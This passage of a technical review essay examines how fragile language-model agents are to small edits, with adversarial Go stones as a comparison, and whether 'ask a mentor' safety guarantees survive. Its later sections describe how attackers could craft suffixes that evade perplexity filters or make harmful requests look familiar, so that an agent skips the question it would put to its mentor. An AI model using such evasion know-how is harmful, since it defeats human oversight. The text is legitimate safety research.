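Some outcomes would also change without any edit. Rabanser and colleagues ran every task five times, using the most predictable setting where the model offered one, and agents that completed a task on one run often failed it on another. Suppose an agent has an 80% chance of completing a task on each run. If it runs once before a harmless edit and once after, the two outcomes will differ 32% of the time even if the edit has no effect. Studies of agents, like studies of refusals, therefore need repeated runs of the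 original task.

Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*, found much larger effects from renaming actions. In 16 simulated environments, they replaced the names of actions with synonyms or meaningless symbols. The prompt still described what each action did, and the tasks stayed the same. The table shows scores on a simulated shopping site and on a set of household tasks described in text. The AgentLM models were trained on recordings of another model's successful runs in the original environments, and the last row shows Qwen3-8B after similar training.

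| Task and model | Original names | Synonyms | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping, GPT-3.5 | 46.0 | 56.4 | 50.5 |
| Shopping, GPT-4o-mini | 48.3 | 44.3 | 38.3 |
| Shopping, GPT-5-mini | 36.2 | 34.2 | 1.3 |
| Shopping, AgentLM-14B | 61.2 | 4.4 | 3.1 |
| Shopping, AgentLM-70B | 50.2 | 2.3 | 0.0 |
| Household, Qwen3-8B before training | 46.0 | 47.0 | 52.0 |
| Household, Qwen3-8B after training | 51.0 | 36.5 | 37.5 |

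On the shopping site, AgentLM-14B had the highest score with the original names and one of the lowest with new ones. The agents often kept trying to use the old names. Training on recorded runs raised Qwen3-8B's household score by 5 points with the original names, but lowered it by 10 to 15 points on equivalent versions with new names.

After the change, an agent has to write a different word to perform the same action. The failing agents wrote the same word as before, so their actions changed. Counting changes in a model's output would have missed this unusual kind of instability.

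Models without this training mostly handled the new names, but GPT-5-mini's performance collapsed with symbols. The cause is unclear because OpenAI has not published that model's full training data.

Clutter is another common change. *AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested ten recent models on 25 professional office tasks and 25 tasks with ordinary software, altering one source of information at a time. Every model scored lower on both sets after the alterations. The average score fell by 21.8% of its original value on the office tasks and 26.4% on the software tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol's scores fell by 5.7% on the office tasks and 12.6% on the software tasks, and Claude Opus 5's fell by 15.8% and 11.6%.

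These averages mix three kinds of edit. Some edits added irrelevant material, which leaves the right action unchanged and so tests stability. Others removed information the agent needed or replaced true information with false information. An agent may fail after those edits because its information is incomplete or wrong. On the office tasks, irrelevant material did the most damage across the five models with separate results for each kind of edit. On the software tasks, removing information from the user's request did the most damage.

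Each model attempted each version of a task only once, so random variation could affect individual scores. Claude Opus 5's score on the software tasks, for example, fell from 32.0 to 28.3, which is less than the 4 points that one task is worth. But random variation can't easily explain why all ten models did worse on both sets.

Xu and colleagues also examined 30 runs in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed after succeeding on the original task. In 27 of them, the agent never mentioned a possible problem. In 13, its first error was to accept a corrupted value and use it in later steps. This shows how one error spreads through a run, although many of the edits had supplied the false value themselves.

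### Extra stones on a Go board

It is hard to verify that an edit to a web page leaves the right action unchanged. This is easier in the board game Go, because a strong program can estimate each player's chance of winning from any position. Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) used these estimates in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?* to test the stability of actions in a discrete setting.

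Lan and colleagues tested Go programs that play far better than any human. Each program has a neural network that suggests moves and estimates who is winning. It usually runs simulations to look ahead from the most promising moves before choosing one. The researchers took positions from recorded games and added one or two stones that should make no difference, usually deep inside territory that one player already controlled. This is a small edit, since a 19 by 19 board has 361 points.

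The judge was KataGo, the strongest of the programs, running 800 simulations. Let V(s) be its estimate of the chance of winning from position s for the player about to move, and Q(s, a) its estimate if that player makes move a. Suppose the program under test chooses move a in the original position s, and move b in the position s′ with the added stones. The main conditions for a successful attack were:

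- The stones make little difference: |V(s) − V(s′)| ≤ 0.1.
- The original move is still good: |Q(s′, a) − V(s′)| ≤ 0.1.
- The new move is a serious mistake: it changes the chance of winning by at least 0.5.

For example, the player might have a 90% chance of winning before the stones and 88% after, and the original move might still leave an 87% chance. If the program now plays a move that leaves only a 30% chance, all three conditions hold. That move reduces the chance of winning far more than the stones did.

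The added stones might also mislead the judge. To reduce this risk, Lan and colleagues made it consider the best move from the original position. Three amateur players then checked 100 of the altered positions. They quickly agreed that the stones were meaningless in 90 of them, and agreed on the other 10 after longer discussion. With the right move as a hint, they recognised every mistake by a program that used only its network, but only 70% of the mistakes by programs that looked ahead, because those mistakes were subtler.

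The next table gives KataGo's results on 19 games that an earlier program, AlphaGo Zero, played against itself. An attack succeeded on a game if the search found at least one position where the added stones led to a serious mistake.

| Simulations before each move | One added stone | One or two added stones |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (network only) | 84% | 100% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 95% | 100% |
| 25 | 79% | 100% |
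| 50 | 21% | 68% |

The paper's abstract gives 58% for 50 simulations, which matches the separate test of whether the program misjudged who was winning. Looking ahead made the program more stable, but only with a fair number of simulations; with five or ten, it still followed the network's bad suggestions.

The program could be very stable on average and still fail this worst-case test on most games, so these rates are weak evidence of how often a random stray stone would matter. Each game offered about 600,000 altered positions on average. If mistakes were scattered at random and the search tried every position, one mistake in about 500,000 positions would be enough to make 68% of games fail.

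Part of the weakness came from the order of moves rather than the stones on the board, because the networks relied heavily on which move came last and the added stones changed which move that was. When Lan and colleagues averaged the network's suggestions over two orderings of the recent moves, the attack's success rate with one added stone fell from 84% to 58%, but with up to two added stones it was still 89%.

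In the Go study, a small, meaningless edit caused a serious mistake even though the inputs were discrete and the programs were extremely good at their task. These two properties are therefore not enough reason to expect stable actions from agents. But a Go network may have different weaknesses from a language model. The researchers also placed the stones themselves and had no method for steering a real game into such a position. A hostile seller can change an agent's input directly, because the site lets sellers write their own listings.

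### A test that would settle the question for agents

Few of these results show a meaningless edit to text changing what a language-model agent does. Johnson and colleagues show it on one small model, using a worst-case search. Gu and colleagues show it for renamed actions, mostly in models trained on the old names. Rabanser and colleagues find that new formats have little average effect, but don't report whether the same tasks succeed before and after the change. In part of their test, Xu and colleagues add irrelevant material and cover stronger models, but they run each case only once. The results on planted text and persuasive tool descriptions are larger and clearer, but they don't test meaningless edits.

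A decisive experiment would bring the method of the Go study to tool observations. It could use a simulated refund office, where the database and the company's rules determine the right decision for each customer, and proceed as follows:

1. Run an agent on many cases and save the exact state just before each decision that matters, such as paying a refund. The experimenter can then ask for that one decision again and again, without errors from earlier steps.
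2. Edit only the latest tool observation, by one, five or twenty tokens. Use new formats, irrelevant text, random tokens and strings found by search. Test planted instructions and false statements separately.
3. Check against the database and rules that each edit leaves the right decision unchanged, and have people read the optimised strings for hidden commands.
4. Repeat the unedited case as often as the edited ones. *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI* (2026) uses unchanged repeats like these to measure random variation.
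5. Compare decisions by their effects rather than their wording. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) does this for whole tasks, by asking whether two equivalent descriptions lead to the same final state.
6. Let some of the runs continue to the end, to see how often the agent notices a wrong decision and repairs it.

The number of trials needed depends on the length of the tasks. If 3,000 random edits caused no wrong decision, the experimenter could be 95% confident that the error rate was below 0.1%. That would still allow up to a 39% chance of an error in 500 steps. Keeping that chance under 1% would require an error rate below 1 in 50,000, and showing this would take about 150,000 edits without a failure.

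To compare text with pictures, the experimenter could give the same agent the same customer record as text in some trials and as a screenshot in others. The right decision would be identical, so any difference in stability would come from the form of the input or the strength of the search. The experimenter could also plant strings and pictures already known to change the agent's decision, to measure how often each search misses one. If the text search found nearly all the planted strings but no others, that would be evidence of stability on text. If optimised strings changed decisions but random edits changed them no more often than repeating the unedited input did, agents would have the same weakness as the Go programs, making mistakes that are rare but that a search can find.

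## What the evidence means for guarantees against catastrophe

An agent that makes serious mistakes on unusual inputs could still be safe if it asked a person before acting on them. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) proves that this can work under certain assumptions. The agent follows a learned policy in familiar situations and asks a trusted mentor in unfamiliar ones. It avoids irreparable errors, which the paper calls catastrophes, almost as well as the mentor does, and the share of steps on which it has to ask shrinks as the run gets longer. The proof assumes that similar situations call for similar actions, and adversarial suffixes might seem to show that this is false for text.

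The agent needs outside help because trial and error fails when errors are permanent. Suppose it must choose between two actions, one that leads to high reward forever and one that leads to low reward forever. Nothing the agent has seen indicates which is which, and it can't reverse its choice.

### How the agent decides when to ask

At each of T steps, the agent observes a state s, which is a list of n numbers describing its situation. Let μ(s, a) be the probability that action a avoids catastrophe in state s, given that none has happened yet. The chance of avoiding catastrophe for the whole run is the product of these probabilities over the T steps. The agent never observes μ and learns only by asking the mentor, who shows it the action they would take. The agent's regret is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe minus its own, and the theorem is that this regret approaches zero as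 T grows. The mentor can be imperfect, but then the agent is only about as safe as the mentor.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, give a more general version of the algorithm:

1. A learned policy proposes an action for the current state.
2. The agent searches its stored states for the nearest one in which the mentor chose that same action.
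3. If the nearest one is farther away than a threshold ε, the agent asks the mentor, takes the mentor's action and stores the state with it.
4. Otherwise, the agent takes the proposed action. It also asks at random on some of these steps, to improve the learned policy.

The later paper also bounds how much reward the agent can lose. It compares the agent with a mentor who starts in the same state and then acts independently, so an agent that ruins its prospects early can't score well by making the best of what remains. If rewards are between 0 and 1 at each step and the agent's added risk of catastrophe over the run is at most R, its total reward falls short of the mentor's by at most (T + 1)R. For a million steps and R = 0.01, the average shortfall is at most about 0.01 per step.

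### Local generalization

The assumption that makes step 4 safe is local generalization. Let π(s) be the action the mentor would take in state s. For some constant L and all pairs of states s and s′,

|μ(s, π(s)) − μ(s, π(s′))| ≤ L · ‖s − s′‖.

Both terms on the left measure the safety of an action taken in state s. In one, the action is the mentor's choice for s, and in the other, it is the mentor's choice for s′. The inequality limits how much safety the agent can lose by using advice from a similar situation.

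The later paper uses the example of a spot on an X-ray. A 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot probably carry similar risks of cancer, so advice about one should be nearly as good for the other. If L were 0.1 per millimetre, using the advice for one spot on the other would lower the probability of avoiding catastrophe by at most 0.01. If the risk jumped above 3 mm, the assumption could fail for states that record size as a single number. Plaut and colleagues reply that a better encoding would treat the two spots as dissimilar. The agent doesn't need to know this encoding or the value of L, as long as it can find the distance to the nearest stored state.

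Local generalization limits how much risk each mistake can add. When the agent acts without asking, the mentor has chosen the same action in some state within ε of the current one, so the action is at most Lε less safe than the mentor's choice. If Lε is 0.001 and the agent takes ten wrong actions over the run, its added risk is at most 0.01.

Plaut and colleagues proved that the agent needs some assumption of this kind. In their counterexample, each state is a random number between 0 and 1, and any action that differs from the mentor's is certain to cause catastrophe. Suppose we divide the range into 30,000 equal sections. The mentor takes action 1 in one secret section and action 0 everywhere else. Over a million steps, an agent that asks 1,000 questions can check at most 1,000 sections, so it has about a 3% chance of finding the secret one. About 33 of the million states will fall in that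 section. An agent that hasn't found it will make an error there if it always chooses 0 in unchecked sections, and will almost certainly make an error somewhere else if it sometimes chooses 1.

Local generalization rules out this case because states on opposite sides of the secret section's edge can be arbitrarily close yet require completely different actions, so no finite L is large enough. Another theorem in the same paper shows that even with local generalization, an agent that rarely asks is almost certain to cause a catastrophe if the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complex. The guarantee therefore also requires the mentor's policy to come from a known class that is simple enough to learn.

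### From fragile networks to a false assumption

One argument against the guarantee is that twenty added tokens can reverse what a language model does, so language models act differently in similar situations. Local generalization assumes that similar situations call for similar actions. On this argument, local generalization is false for text, and the guarantee fails.

This argument is mistaken because the inequality concerns the right action in a situation, not what a network does. It depends on the world (through μ), the mentor and the distance, but not on the agent's network. Let s′ be a harmful request and s the same request with an adversarial suffix. A human mentor refuses both, so π(s) and π(s′) are the same action, the left side of the inequality is zero, and the inequality holds however close the two texts are. Adversarial suffixes are therefore an easy case for local generalization,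 since they leave the right action unchanged.

Adding "not" to "You may delete the old backup" is a much harder case. A mentor deletes the backup after one version and keeps it after the other, so the left side can be as large as 1 for texts that differ by one token. But this difficulty comes from language itself, so an agent with a perfectly stable network would face it too.

The limit on how bad each mistake can be also holds when the learned policy is fragile. If a suffix makes the policy propose answering a harmful request, the agent searches for a nearby state in which the mentor answered. If the mentor has refused every request like this one, the agent finds no such state and asks the mentor.

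A fragile policy can still make more wrong proposals, so the proof has to limit their number as well as the risk each one adds. It limits the number by using a learning algorithm with a proven bound on its errors for the mentor's class of policies. A large language model has no such bound. If an engineer used one to propose actions, each mistake made without asking the mentor would still add at most Lε to the risk, but the total risk would no longer have a proven limit.

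### Where fragility does matter

Fragility can make local generalization false if the mentor is itself a network. Both papers are mainly about human supervisors, such as a doctor who oversees AI surgeons, but *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) also allows trusted AI policies as mentors. Suppose such a mentor refuses a harmful request but complies when a suffix is added. An agent that stores the suffixed request and applies what it learned to the plain one would comply where the mentor would refuse. If the encoding places the two requests close together, the inequality can fail for any moderate L.

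The guarantee would then have a further weakness, because it only compares the agent with the mentor. If the mentor complies with the request with the adversarial suffix, an agent that also complies has zero regret.

Fragility also matters if a network measures the distance between states. The agent acts without asking the mentor when the current state looks close to one where the mentor chose the same action, so an attacker could search for a string that makes a harmful request look close to a harmless one that the mentor answered. In the small model that Arditi and colleagues examined, one suffix moved the refusal signal for harmful requests to about its level for harmless ones. A detector that relied on that signal would have treated the attacked requests as familiar.

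An attacker who chooses the inputs can also break an assumption in one version of the theorem, that the states are σ-smooth. This means that at each step, no set of states is more than 1/σ times as likely as it is under a fixed baseline distribution, such as the uniform one. If working suffixes have a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰ under the baseline and σ is 0.01, the agent's chance of meeting one at any given step is at most 10⁻⁴⁸. An attacker who finds one such suffix and puts it on every page the agent reads violates this bound.

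The other version lets an adversary choose every state but restricts the mentor to a narrower class of policies. The permitted classes exclude even the set of all policies that compare one number with any cut-off between 0 and 1. (In the earlier paper, Plaut and colleagues handle that set with a separate algorithm, for states consisting of one number.) The theoretical guarantee against attackers therefore requires a mentor whose decisions fit a very simple description, and it assumes that the attacker cannot corrupt the distances.

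### Whether attack strings look unfamiliar

Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm must compute distances between states perfectly. They compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, and building one remains a major open problem. An imperfect detector might still be useful if adversarial strings looked obviously strange.

GCG suffixes are usually gibberish. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) tested filters based on perplexity, which measures how unlikely a language model finds a text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average of −log p over the tokens, where p is the probability the model gave each token. If every token had a probability of 1 in 10, the perplexity would be 10. Gibberish has a far higher perplexity than ordinary prose.

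Jain and colleagues set the filter's threshold at the highest perplexity among a set of harmful requests without suffixes, so it flagged none of those requests. They also tried a version that checks the text in windows of ten tokens, because averaging over a long normal passage can hide a short strange one. They ran both filters with five open models from 2023.

| Filter | Suffixed prompts flagged | Ordinary prompts flagged, average | Ordinary prompts flagged, range across models |
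|---|---|---|---|
| Whole prompt | 99% to 100% | 6.3% | 2.7% to 11.1% |
| Windows of ten tokens | 100% | 8.9% | 2.5% to 16.2% |

Jain and colleagues consider these false-alarm rates too high for a system that discards every prompt it flags, but they think a filter is useful if it passes suspicious prompts to another defence. Asking a mentor would be one such defence.

They also tested an attacker who knows about the filter, by adding a penalty for unlikely text to GCG's loss. With twenty tokens, the search could not make suffixes both effective and likely. At a penalty that let almost all suffixes past the whole-prompt filter, only about a fifth got past the windowed one, and attacks succeeded about as rarely as they did without a suffix. Ten-token suffixes succeeded 52% of the time, and 32% got past the windowed filter. Most of this apparent protection came from the weakness of the search.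 *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* shows that newer searches can also produce fluent suffixes, so an attack need not contain unlikely text.

Detectors of adversarial images have a poor record. Jain and colleagues note that attackers have broken them even when the detector's weights were secret. They also cite a 2022 result by Tramer implying that finding a strong detector should be as hard as finding a robust model. If so, protecting a fragile policy with a strong detector is no easier than making the policy robust.

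Even the detection rates in the table would not be good enough for the theorem to hold. Under the theorem, the share of steps with a question approaches zero, but a filter that always flags 6.3% of ordinary inputs causes about 63,000 questions in every million steps, however long the agent has been running. Similarly, if a fixed share of attacks always gets through, the added risk grows with the number of attacks.

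A perplexity filter would also miss many dangerous inputs. For example, it would pass "You may not delete the old backup" because the sentence is ordinary English, but an agent that had learned only from the version without "not" would still need to ask.

### The cost of many dimensions

Even with perfect distances, the agent must ask a great many questions when its states consist of many numbers. If every possible state must have a stored example within a tenth of the range, the agent needs about ten examples when a state is a single number, but could need around 10¹⁰⁰ when a state is 100 numbers.

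In the later paper, the share of steps with a question scales as T^(−1/(2n+2)), ignoring constants, and the threshold is ε = T^(−1/(n+1)). The table gives both values for a run of a million steps, and the run length needed to reduce the share to 10%.

| Numbers in the state, n | Share of steps with a question | Threshold ε | Steps needed for a 10% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 0.001 | 10⁴ |
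| 10 | 53% | 0.28 | 10²² |
| 100 | 93% | 0.87 | 10²⁰² |

With the settings used in the theorem, these shares are the exact rates at which the agent asks at random, not just pessimistic limits. They apply even if every state is familiar, because the threshold rises with n. At ε = 0.87, one wrong action can reduce safety by up to 0.87L, so the agent has to ask almost constantly to keep wrong actions rare.

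Ignoring constants also makes the theorem's limit on the number of questions look tighter than it is. One omitted term is the greatest distance between any two states in the run, raised to the power n. If that distance is 2 and n is 100, the term is about 10³⁰, and the limit is too large to be useful. Representations of text usually have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and even the small Pythia-70M uses 512 per token.

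Plaut and colleagues concede that when n is large, their bounds are barely better than asking at every step. They suggest starting the agent with a set of recorded examples, so it wouldn't have to cover the whole space by asking. Real situations may also vary in far fewer ways than the number of dimensions suggests, in which case an engineer might use a smaller n. But the engineer would need evidence for that smaller number. If it is too low, the threshold will be too small, and the agent may treat most states as unfamiliar and keep asking about them.

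The problem remains when the agent has no mentor. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, studied an agent that can safely do nothing when a situation looks too unfamiliar. They assume that the reward from acting changes gradually with the input. Their upper bound on regret also grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, and they describe the bound as most meaningful when there are few dimensions.

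### Familiar texts under edit distance and embedding distance

The algorithm could instead use edit distance, an obvious choice for text. For runs longer than one step, the formula for ε gives a threshold below 1. Since edit distances are whole numbers, only identical texts would fall within the threshold. A web page that shows the current time would be unfamiliar on every visit. The agent would be safe because it would ask about almost everything, but it would never learn to work alone.

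If the threshold were raised to one edit, the agent would treat the backup instruction with "not" as familiar once it had seen the version without it, and vice versa. If the mentor deleted the backup after one version, the agent could delete it after the other. Deleting the wrong backup can reduce the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 1 to 0, so L must be at least 1 per edit. But with L = 1, the inequality holds for any mentor and any world, so it is as empty as the Lipschitz bounds under edit distance. Dividing all distances by 100 wouldn't help, because although up to 87 edits would then fall within a threshold of 0.87, L would also be multiplied by 100.

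Embedding distance allows finer gradations, but the required threshold can be tiny. Cao found cosine similarities of up to 0.97 between a sentence and its negation. For vectors of length 1, a similarity of c corresponds to a distance of √(2 − 2c), so 0.97 corresponds to about 0.245. If an instruction and its negation were that close, and following the wrong one were certain to cause a catastrophe, L would have to be at least 4.1. Keeping the risk of catastrophe from one wrong action below 0.001 would then require a threshold of about 0.00024. The typos in *Prototype Transformer* had an average similarity of 0.775, which corresponds to a distance of 0.67. That figure comes from a different encoder, but it is so far above the threshold that the agent would probably have to ask about nearly every typo.

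If texts have a limited length and different texts have different embeddings, there is a smallest distance between any two different texts, so some finite L always satisfies the inequality. Experiments with suffixes therefore cannot show that local generalization is false for every L, but they can show that L must be large. A large L weakens the guarantee because the limit on added risk is proportional to L.

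### A guarantee without distances

Ebtekar and Cohen describe an agent that does not measure similarity and starts out believing that a huge negative reward is possible, although the true rewards lie between 0 and 1. After a long run of good rewards, it has little to gain from trying anything new and much to lose. It gives control to a mentor whenever the reward it expects falls below a fixed level, and also at random times, less and less often.

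Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if a short program can detect a kind of event, the agent's own choices will not trigger it before a mentor has. The limit on regret doesn't worsen with the number of dimensions, but the mentor still has to take control often. If the agent discounts future rewards by 10% per step, at step one million it has a 1% chance per step of starting a random mentor episode, and each episode lasts about 23 steps. The mentor is therefore in control roughly a fifth of the time at that point, though this share keeps falling.

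This guarantee depends on other strong assumptions. The agent's prior beliefs must include the true environment, and no computer can run the ideal version of the agent exactly. The theorem also rules out only new kinds of events. Once a mentor has deleted one backup for a good reason, deleting a backup is no longer new, and the theorem may not rule out the agent deleting the wrong one. The theorem would cover "deleting a backup that the user wanted to keep" only if a short program could recognise that event.

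### Narrow tasks and open text

Defenders of the mentor guarantee can accept all the evidence on fragile networks and treat it as a reason to use the algorithm, since unreliable proposals should be compared with what a mentor has done in similar cases. Engineers can also choose tasks in which distance is easy to measure. In a refund office, the amount, the age of the purchase and the number of earlier refunds might be enough to decide most cases. With these three numbers as inputs (n = 3), the theorem's settings would require the algorithm to ask the mentor on about 18% of a million steps. If ordinary software read the numbers from a database and measured the distance without a network, a suffix in the customer's message could not change it.

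This defence works because it removes free text from the state. Critics can reply that people want language-model agents because the agents can act on free text. If a language model has to reduce an email to three numbers, an attacker can attack that model, as Wu and colleagues did when they used altered pictures to mislead the model that wrote captions for an agent.

A short list of numbers may also omit a detail that matters. Suppose two refund requests have the same amount, age and history, but one customer writes that a thief has taken over the account. The database records the two states identically, so the distance between them is zero, but the right actions differ. No value of L can then satisfy the inequality. Adding detail to the state could fix this, but it would increase the number of dimensions and therefore the number of questions.

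The critics' reply is stronger for agents that read open text, because no known encoding of such text keeps different cases apart with few enough dimensions for the agent to become self-sufficient. The defence is stronger for narrow tasks with reliable records. Before relying on the guarantee, an engineer could collect pairs of situations that call for different actions and find the pair the chosen encoding places closest together. The safety lost by using the wrong action, divided by that distance, gives a minimum value for L. If the resulting limit on added risk is above 1, the theorem offers no protection for that task.
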